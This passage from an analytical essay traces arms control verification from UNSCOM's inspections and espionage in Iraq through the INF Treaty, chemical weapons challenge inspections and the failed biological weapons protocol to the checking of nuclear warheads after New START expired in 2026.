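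Coe and Vaynman count Kamil's defection as evidence that the United States could not have monitored Iraq from outside. Vice-President Dick Cheney later concluded from it that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. That is a little unfair to UNSCOM, which had exposed the biological programme before Kamil left, although it had not found out about the weapons. Most of what UNSCOM had missed no longer existed when he defected, because Iraq had destroyed the weapons by 1992. In 2004 the CIA judged that major concealment had ended in 1995. But at the time, Iraq's new admissions persuaded Western analysts that it was a skilled deceiver and would tell the truth only when caught.

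### The agencies that hid weapons also guarded Saddam

UNSCOM responded by investigating Iraq's concealment methods. This led it to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which protected Saddam. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes a set of deliberately overlapping agencies that guarded the president, watched for coups, and helped to obtain and conceal weapons. It was hard for inspectors to study the concealment without also learning about Saddam's bodyguards. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, told members of the Security Council that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

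Saddam had good reason to worry, since the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that this fear, rather than hidden weapons, explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s, and Coe and Vaynman build on his evidence. In recorded meetings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with its security, such as the presidential palaces. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so UNSCOM could not ignore them. But Saddam lived in them, so inspectors would see how his guards protected him.

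The UN made two compromises over such sites. In June 1996 Ekeus agreed that only a small team would enter places that Iraq classed as sensitive. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, accepted special procedures for eight presidential sites, under which diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The Security Council endorsed the 1998 agreement in a resolution that threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it broke its promises of access. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of UN texts, includes both documents.

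The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, which urged a hard line before the 2003 invasion, argued that renegotiated rules of this kind had weakened the original inspections. The criticism had merit, because a host that can delay a visit has time to clear a room. The compromises also did little to address Iraq's main worry, because they limited how many people entered a building and who went with them, but not where the information went afterwards.

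### Espionage and the strikes of December 1998

Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. Journalists have documented two eavesdropping operations, with stronger evidence for the first.

American officials confirmed in January 1999 that the United States had collected intelligence through an UNSCOM eavesdropping operation, as Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999). Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, had approved the operation in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners around Iraq and recorded the coded messages of Saddam's security forces, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded them. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming, but the security forces used the same frequencies when they guarded Saddam.

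In March 1998 the United States took over the operation with automated equipment that sent the messages to its National Security Agency. The United States gave UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy what it considered relevant to weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not be sure it was getting everything relevant. American officials said the material they kept had been of little use against Saddam.

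Gellman (1999) revealed the second operation two months later. UNSCOM's monitoring system covered more than 300 sites, and from March 1996 radio relays carried its camera images to Baghdad. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to intercept messages between Iraqi army commanders. UNSCOM did not know about this and had no use for the messages, which were about matters such as troop movements.

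Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians had often taken the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. CBS News reported that a White House spokesman also refused to discuss whether Washington had kept UNSCOM uninformed. The evidence is weaker still for a further claim, that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman repeat it only as a report.

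UNSCOM needed advanced equipment to get past Iraq's concealment, but the few governments that could supply it would not share the results with everyone. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999) quotes Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, as saying that letting in the French, the Chinese and the Russians "would kill it". The third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman discuss would have to control its own equipment and data, but UNSCOM controlled neither.

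Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998. In December Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections, and he withdrew his staff just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Many accounts, including *Sanctions with Inspectors*, wrongly say that Iraq threw them out, an error that the media-watch group FAIR has repeatedly corrected.

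The official aim of the bombing was to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction and threaten its neighbours. The defence analyst William Arkin (1999) published a breakdown of the target list in the *Washington Post*:

| Official category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces | 20 | 18 |
| Security for weapons of mass destruction | 18 | 18 |
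| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |

Arkin sorted the targets differently and counted 49 that belonged to the regime and 13 connected with chemical and biological weapons or missiles. The "security" category consisted of headquarters and barracks of the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and similar bodies. Both descriptions are defensible, since these units hid weapons and also protected Saddam.

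The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, insisted on bombing only sites that his staff could identify with high confidence, and they could not locate the chemical and biological weapons sites precisely enough. The small number of weapons sites targeted therefore does not prove that the planners' real aim was to bring down the government. Arkin, who had also consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts, reported that UNSCOM's folders on individual buildings became the basis for the targeting folders. If so, direct inspection improved the verifier's prospects in a conflict, which is the risk identified in the bargaining model.

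### A new inspectorate and an old suspicion

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained. According to The Washington Institute, the resolution offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good cooperation. It also made the inspectors UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Many UNSCOM inspectors had been on loan from governments that kept paying them, which Iraq cited as a reason to call them spies.

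The new terms of employment made it harder for a government to direct inspectors, but could not stop them from talking after they went home. They also did not persuade Iraq to admit UNMOVIC, which it kept out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. By then the Security Council had given inspectors the same access to palaces as to other sites. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for him. The inspectors began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. They left in March 2003, after less than four months, too short a time to judge whether the new terms kept Iraq's secrets any safer.

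The World (2012) recounts that American intelligence agencies claimed before the invasion that Iraq was hiding stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within a decade. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam had wanted to keep the ability to restart them once sanctions ended. American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these were left over from the 1980s.

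Coe and Vaynman note that the 2002 assessment rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, analysts did not take the lack of direct evidence as a sign that there was nothing to find. They also misread evidence of compliance. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, played the UN a recording in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove references to "nerve agents". Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later military study, which concluded that this order was part of Iraq's attempt to comply. The United States acted on a false alarm, a possibility the bargaining model leaves out. In a 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA blamed analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism".

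### Why Iraq obstructed

For years, the leading explanation was that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. That statement fits a fear of exposure at least as well, because he also said that inspectors would have shown Iran where to strike. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence of a bluff. Saddam told his own colleagues in 1998, "We have nothing; not even one screw," and Iraq insisted in public that it had disarmed, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to deter its enemies by bluffing.

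The same chapter makes a better case for another explanation, that Iraq's leaders came to believe sanctions would stay whatever they did. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and got nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". He later described the choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. American policy gave him grounds for believing this. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made it official policy to seek the overthrow of his government.

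The chapter also attributes Iraq's partial confessions to fear of punishment. Any new admission might bring further penalties, so Iraq's leaders admitted only what they thought others already knew. After Kamil's defection, they assumed that others knew much more, so they disclosed more. The chapter acknowledges that its theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002.

Each explanation fits some years better than others. Fear of exposure explains which visits Iraq blocked after 1995, and why palaces and security offices caused more trouble than factories. It explains 1991 poorly, because Iraq was then concealing weapons programmes. Nor does it easily explain why Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998, only months after letting inspectors into the presidential sites under Annan's procedures. Lost hope of sanctions relief fits that decision better. Braut-Hegghammer argues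 in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq also could not always reveal as much as Saddam wanted, because officials feared he would be angry about new disclosures even when he had authorised them.

Coe and Vaynman argue that without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that inspectors could have reached the necessary certainty at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked under a military occupation that had captured the government's archives and many of its officials. Inspectors in a sovereign Iraq would have had neither, and would still have lacked the records Iraq destroyed in 1991. Coe and Vaynman also assume that Washington would have settled for disarmament. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, President Bush said privately in March 2003 that American forces would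 go in even if Saddam left the country.

### Imposed and negotiated inspections

Iraq accepted inspections after a military defeat and under the threat of more war. UNSCOM's mandate of direct access to everything is therefore good evidence of what verifiers ask for when the prover cannot refuse, but poor evidence of what a prover would agree to freely. A government that negotiates freely can demand the same access in return, or write protections for its secrets into the agreement before inspections begin. Iraq could seek protections only after inspections had begun, one kind of site at a time.

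In March 1999 the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, called Iraq a unique case because other arms control arrangements are voluntary, and said nobody should treat UNSCOM as a precedent. But a state that is free to refuse inspectors can consider Iraq's experience when it decides whether to admit them. The risk that inspectors will pass secrets to their own governments is the same whether an agreement is voluntary or imposed, and it is greatest where the people who run the restricted activity also guard the government.

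*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares Iraq with three other cases of cheating, including Germany after the First World War. It concludes that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, and judges that Desert Fox did more harm than good. All four cases involve violations, as it acknowledges, so the comparison cannot show how often imposed agreements succeed.

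Keiger (2006) also compares Iraq with Germany and notes that both inspectorates lasted barely seven years. He blames this on the inspectorates' lack of independent intelligence and on disputes among the victors. France had admitted that the supervision of Germany worked, so the inspectors' ability to detect cheating may have mattered less than the victors' willingness to keep them there. The coalition against Iraq also divided. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by easing sanctions, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

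## Inspection at any time and place in the missile and chemical weapons treaties

Parties to a mutual agreement can usually demand access to each other's sites in return for admitting inspectors, whereas Iraq could not demand access to American sites. During the 1980s the United States demanded very broad inspection rights in separate negotiations over intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons. It later settled for less in both, largely because the other parties would have had the same rights in America.

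### The American demand of March 1987

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify the ban on their own, because crews could move the missiles at night on mobile launchers. Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, admitted in August 1987 that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" the Soviet Union might have (*In Focus*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987).

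Staples (1988), in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, circulated a classified history of the talks that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had written for the Senate. It records that on 12 March 1987 American negotiators presented an inspection plan that called for a full exchange of data, inspectors at the destruction of missiles, continuous monitoring of declared facilities, and short-notice inspections of both declared and suspect sites.

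In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an official explained that the host would have had no right to refuse an inspection. About 200 people from each side would have lived permanently in the other country, at between six and fourteen missile facilities. The official conceded that the Soviets could in principle ask to visit CIA headquarters. He expected both sides to hold back, because the United States would then ask to visit KGB headquarters and the Soviets had more to lose. The CIA had made a similar judgement in 1951.

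Coe and Vaynman date the demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. They argue that the trade-off between transparency and security blocked agreement in that round, and that narrower inspections made it possible in the next. The agency's history doesn't fit this sequence well. It dates the detailed demand to only nine months before the signing, and attributes the failure of the first round mainly to a dispute over numbers. The Soviet Union wanted to keep many of its SS-20 missiles while NATO deployed no American equivalents, and it walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles were due to arrive. The history covers those early years only briefly, so American officials may have raised broad inspections before 1987, but verification does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the first round.

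### The Soviet response

Earlier Soviet leaders had refused to let foreigners inspect their missile sites. In April 1987 Gorbachev told the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, "We shall be demanding verification and inspection everywhere," according to a Soviet news agency report that Time quoted. The National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from both governments, concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the "any time and place" proposal and were willing to go further.

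That describes Gorbachev's public position better than it describes the Soviet draft treaty, which followed on 27 April. According to the history that Staples circulated, the draft included most of the American measures in some form but left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to confirm the initial data. It also went beyond the American plan by including access to test ranges, training sites, private factories and American bases in third countries. By June Soviet negotiators were asking for access to American bases anywhere in the world. The Soviet Union had far fewer bases abroad, so its negotiators, too, were asking for the most access where their own country had the least to show.

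Drawing on memoirs and Politburo records, Coe and Vaynman argue that Soviet political leaders became more open partly because they had stopped believing the military's warnings. The leaders concluded that the generals wanted to hide waste and incompetence, which inspectors might expose without changing the balance of power. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Marshal Akhromeev, objected that inspectors of the forces in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him.

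Gorbachev also wanted a quick agreement. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to make a major new offer while Reagan was still in office, and argued that concessions need not harm Soviet security. An offer of unlimited inspection was useful for getting a quick agreement even if nobody accepted it. Time reported that when the Americans reduced their inspection demands in August, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov praised the change. A government that really wanted inspectors everywhere would have had little reason to praise it.

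### The American retreat

Until July 1987 the two sides planned to keep 100 warheads each outside Europe. On 22 July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban instead. About a month later the United States presented a much smaller inspection plan, which dropped the resident inspectors at missile plants and limited surprise visits to a few facilities.

Officials disagreed in public about the reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, some told reporters that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies, and that the worldwide ban was secondary. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to keep challenge inspections away from places where visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to Soviet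 inspectors near their own sensitive bases.

A day later, State Department spokeswoman Phyllis Oakley denied that the United States had softened its position. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, she attributed the change to the worldwide ban, which would leave fewer opportunities for cheating. The same report quoted Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who worried that the Soviets would use inspections to acquire technology unrelated to the treaty.

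Oakley's explanation deserves some weight. American negotiators had been telling the Soviets since April that a total ban would be simpler to verify. Under such a ban, a single sighting of a missile proves a violation, and a cheater cannot pass off training or test flights as legal. In the bargaining model, however, a total ban needs more monitoring than a limit of 100. But the two countries had roughly 24,000 warheads in their long-range arsenals, and a few hidden intermediate-range missiles would have added little to these. The ban therefore probably did make verification easier on balance.

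The ban explains only part of the retreat. Oakley said that monitors at missile plants were no longer necessary because the plants would have to close. Three weeks earlier, Carlucci had cited evidence that the Soviets made the SS-20 in the same plant as the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty would allow. He had stressed that this made on-site inspection more important. He had also said that the intelligence agencies were divided over the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories, with some wanting exemptions.

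The agency's history, written for senators who had to vote on the treaty, gives both reasons. After Gorbachev accepted the ban, the U.S. government weighed the value of inspecting suspect Soviet sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive or privately owned places in the United States. It decided that more limited inspections served American interests better. The government was now reasoning as a prover, though five months earlier it had demanded "anywhere, anytime" inspections as a verifier. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, later wrote in his memoir that having to accept the monitoring the United States wanted for the Soviet Union had begun to look like a very unfavorable trade-off.

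The United States may never have wanted the "anywhere, anytime" inspections it asked for. Time reported that some hard-liners saw the demand as a way to make the Soviets reject an agreement. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) likewise reported that parts of the administration argued for such inspections because they were unrealistic. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association told Time that nobody had thought seriously about Soviet inspections of American facilities. He was exaggerating, since the official who spoke in March had already considered a visit to the CIA. But the agencies with the most to hide may have had little reason to oppose a proposal that they expected Moscow to reject.

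The episode is therefore better evidence of what provers want than of what verifiers want. The American demand may have been partly a bluff, but the objections came from people who expected inspectors to arrive. The European allies' objections are especially informative because these countries would have had Soviet inspectors near their bases without gaining the right to inspect Soviet bases. Their concerns, especially West Germany's, had already delayed the American plan in March.

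### What the missile treaty allowed

| | American plan, March 1987 | American plan, August 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect sites | Inspection on demand, with no right of refusal | Surprise inspection of a few facilities | No inspection |
| Declared sites | Inspection at short notice and continuous monitoring | Periodic inspection | Inspection at short notice |
| Permanent presence | About 200 people from each side at 6 to 14 facilities | None | Up to 30 inspectors from each side at one plant |

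Plant monitoring came back because of the problem Carlucci had described. In October 1987 the Soviets said that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 looked alike from outside but were not interchangeable. They then proposed that American inspectors monitor the assembly plant at Votkinsk. In return, Soviet inspectors would monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made stages for the American Pershing II missile. The arrangement was to last up to thirteen years.

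Inspectors at the gates could take images of every missile canister that left and open eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American sensor at Votkinsk could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles outside, on request up to six times a year, so that American satellites could see them.

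Elsewhere the two sides exchanged lists of sites, with photographs and diagrams, and inspectors checked them. The Soviets at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles the host showed them. The final rules gave inspectors access to every structure or object on a declared site that could hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. The rules also protected sensitive information and required inspectors not to interfere unnecessarily with other work at the site. Because missiles are large, a size limit let inspectors look for them without exposing many smaller secret items.

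Inspections also took place in countries that were not parties to the treaty. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain agreed to admit Soviet inspectors to American missile sites on their territory, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit American inspectors to Soviet sites. The United States negotiated the conditions with its allies so that they did not have to negotiate with the Soviet Union.

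The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Three years later, both countries had destroyed all their declared missiles and launchers (Richter, *Implementing the INF-Treaty*). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive. When the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, the leaders of the American and Soviet teams signed the inspection report, as shown on the cover of Harahan (2019), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

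None of this ruled out hidden missiles, as a statement filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledged while defending the treaty's inspections as effective. In 1990 a disclosure by East Germany, rather than an inspection, revealed that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had transferred them before the signing and had not mentioned them in the negotiations. Whether the transfer broke the treaty was open to dispute, but inspectors who could visit only declared sites were unlikely to find the missiles.

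### Chemical weapons and managed access

Governments were discussing the same problem at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where they were negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft. Its Article X would have required a party to open any military or government-owned site within 24 hours of a request, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union complained that this would expose nearly all of its industry, which the state owned, but little of America's. The complaint was reasonable, and the United States later revised the article.

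In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered very strict inspection of chemical weapons installations. Time magazine counted this among the offers that prompted American negotiators to reduce their demands in the missile talks. They took longer to do so in the chemical talks. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites and found that the host could usually protect its secrets by negotiating access room by room, which became known as managed access. In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in a proposal that gave the host much more control over where inspectors went. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, is stricter than that proposal but keeps much of its approach.

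Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly carries out routine inspections of declared sites. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere on a party's territory, declared or not, so state A could request one if it suspected state B of making nerve agent at an undeclared army depot. Article IX and Part X of the Verification Annex set out the procedure.

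A sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. A must name the site, mark the site's boundary (the "requested perimeter") and explain its suspicion. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither A nor B may vote. A may propose an observer to accompany the inspectors. B can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the report.

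B cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate the site's boundary and the team's access inside it. The time limits start when the team reaches the airport or other point of entry that B has designated.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General notifies B | At least 12 hours before the team arrives |
| The Council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request |
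| B starts to record vehicles leaving the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival |
| B may propose a different perimeter | Within 24 hours of arrival |
| B brings the team to the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| B's perimeter becomes final if the two sides have not agreed on one | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| B gives access inside the perimeter | Within 108 hours of arrival |
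| The team finishes its inspection | Within 84 hours, unless B agrees to more |

The perimeter that B proposes must enclose the whole of the one A requested, so B cannot use the negotiation to exclude a building. Once the team is in place it can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, though not people or their private cars. Inside the perimeter, B and the team negotiate what the inspectors will see. B may:

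- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, displays and stores
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to chemicals listed in the Convention and their breakdown products
- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places.

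The restriction on samples serves the same purpose as the electronic barriers that engineers have designed for warheads, because inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present and little else. With random selection, most of the site stays closed, but B cannot safely use any of the buildings for weapons because it does not know which ones the team will pick.

If B gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer A's suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. B may take account of constitutional limits on searches, but may not use them to hide a violation. The inspectors report how far B cooperated, and the Council then decides whether B has broken the Convention and whether A abused its right to request an inspection.

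These rules let the verifier inspect directly but leave the prover considerable control. Their main weakness is delay, since the notice and the longest permitted wait total 120 hours. That is enough time to remove documents or small pieces of equipment, and for part of it only B's own staff are recording what leaves. Traces of chemical agents are harder to remove from a building than papers are, so the delay probably matters less for a production plant than for a small store of sealed munitions.

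The United States, which had proposed inspection without refusal in 1984, has gone further in protecting itself. Its 1998 implementing law allows the President to deny an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives no party a right to refuse. The Senate also made it a condition of ratification that no samples leave the country for analysis.

### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

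No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. The threat of inspection may have prevented violations by some countries, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have publicly accused others of serious violations and still not used the procedure. Britain held Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, but did not request an inspection in Russia. OPCW investigators have blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, and again no party requested a challenge inspection.

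The accuser also takes a considerable risk. It needs to know which building to name, and may have to reveal intelligence to justify the choice. If inspectors find nothing, either because the suspicion was wrong or because the host used its five days to conceal the evidence, the accused state can claim that the inspection cleared it. It may also demand an inspection in return, and managed access would reduce but not eliminate the damage from that inspection.

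Other procedures are often more useful. A state can ask another for clarification, directly or through the Executive Council. After an attack, investigators can learn more from victims, munitions and soil than from a factory that may have closed years before. In Syria, the OPCW used special fact-finding missions to gather this kind of evidence.

States can value a right of inspection when they negotiate a treaty and later decide that using it would do them more harm than good. The risk to the accuser and the availability of other methods seem to explain the lack of requests better than deterrence does, although governments rarely say why they did not make one. The lack of past requests may also make the next one harder, since a request under a procedure that nobody has used looks more like an accusation than a check.

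### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it with a large secret programme. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol to add declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes. The negotiations collapsed soon afterwards.

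Mahley argued that methods suited to other weapons would not work for biology. Ordinary laboratories and vaccine plants have equipment that could also make weapons, so a visit would rarely show whether a country was complying, but it could reveal American work on defence against biological weapons and the trade secrets of American companies. He also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

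The same inspections can be both too weak to catch a cheater and too intrusive to accept, though critics found this odd. Both complaints are typical of the "dead zone" in which Vaynman and Volpe placed biotechnology.

American drug companies lobbied hard against parts of the draft. Their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected, but was more willing to accept investigations of a specific suspicion, with safeguards. Companies feared losing production methods and microbial strains that had taken years to develop, and worried that the public would see a visit as a sign of guilt. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification, so industry does not always side with the prover's most cautious officials.

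Supporters of the protocol replied that managed access would have protected these secrets. The draft let the host decide how much access to give, and British trial visits to pharmaceutical plants suggested that companies could answer inspectors' questions without revealing confidential information. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, argued that the protocol would have protected companies at least as well as the chemical treaty.

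Managed access answers much of the industry's objection to visits, but it works less well for samples. A chemical test can be limited to showing whether a listed substance is present. A sample of living cells from a factory may itself be the company's secret, and whoever has it may be able to grow more. A host could refuse samples or insist on testing them at the plant, but inspectors would then learn less. Managed access also does nothing about Mahley's first complaint, because it cannot make a legal vaccine plant look different from an illegal one.

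Trade secrets were probably not the government's only concern. In their history of the Soviet programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that the United States had already opposed stronger inspections in 1991, primarily to protect its own biodefence work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects, including a small plant in Nevada built to show how easily someone could produce germs for weapons. Officials described the projects as defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, so Washington had a strong reason to keep them away even if it was complying.

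The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. Its mandate covers compliance and verification and allows for legally binding measures. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. In December 2024 it nearly agreed to create two bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation and assistance, but neither would have carried out inspections. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with a verification system based on artificial intelligence. He did not explain how the system would work or whether it would apply to American laboratories.

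## Checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design

A factory owner can cover a machine or lock up documents before inspectors arrive, but this helps less with a nuclear warhead, because the object the inspectors need to examine is itself secret. Physicists have been working on the problem since the 1990s. Several of their methods would let a verifier check a warhead directly and learn little except that it is genuine, but no treaty has yet used one.

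### What radiation reveals about a warhead

Nuclear warheads contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both. Each isotope of these metals emits gamma rays at particular energies, so a good detector can show that there is plutonium inside a closed container. But the same measurement also reveals the mix of isotopes, through the relative strengths of the gamma rays. It gives clues about how thick the metal is and what surrounds it, because metal absorbs low-energy rays more easily than high-energy ones. Neutron measurements can give the mass of the plutonium. Inspectors can also send a beam of neutrons through the warhead to get a picture of its inside, much like a medical X-ray.

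*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains why governments guard information about warhead design. It could help another country or group build weapons or make them smaller. A rival could also use it to model the owner's weapons more precisely, which might reduce the owner's confidence in its own deterrent.

In the bargaining model, the verifier has no reason of its own to want a barrier. Warhead inspections can be an exception. The NPT forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and forbids those countries to seek or accept such help. A country without nuclear weapons that sends inspectors therefore has its own reason to avoid learning how a warhead is designed.

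### Covers and neutron detectors under START and New START

For decades, Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. When inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile, simple barriers were enough to hide their design.

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors who arrived at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile. The host covered each of its warheads, then opened the missile's front end so that the inspectors could count the covered objects. If the host said one of the objects was not a warhead, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector next to it. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, so a reading no higher than the natural background supported the host's claim.

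The detector revealed nothing about warhead design because inspectors used it only on objects that the host said were not nuclear. It could not prove that an object was a warhead, but a limit on deployed warheads did not require such proof. A state that wants to exceed a limit has to pass off warheads as something else, and it gains nothing by declaring other objects to be warheads. However, the detector could miss highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

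Covers can also hide too much. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, the US State Department complained that Russian covers had sometimes prevented inspectors from confirming that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed. Under New START, each warhead had its own cover, which made the warheads easier to count.

The INF Treaty had allowed a slightly more revealing measurement. At former SS-20 bases, American inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a closed missile canister. The neutron pattern showed whether the canister held an SS-25, with one warhead, or a banned SS-20, with three, but it was too coarse to show how the warheads worked.

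### What has applied since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, stopped the required data exchanges, though both countries said they would keep to the limits.

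President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. After Axios reported that negotiators had discussed an informal extension of at least six months, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal. In late September 2026, he said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)).

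For now, neither country has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces. Satellites can still find missile silos and submarine bases, but they cannot show how many warheads are on a missile.

A future treaty may also need stricter checks than New START did. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. (This is more than New START's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) The treaty did not count stored warheads or short-range tactical weapons. Inspectors can't identify a stored warhead by the missile carrying it, so they would have to examine the warhead itself.

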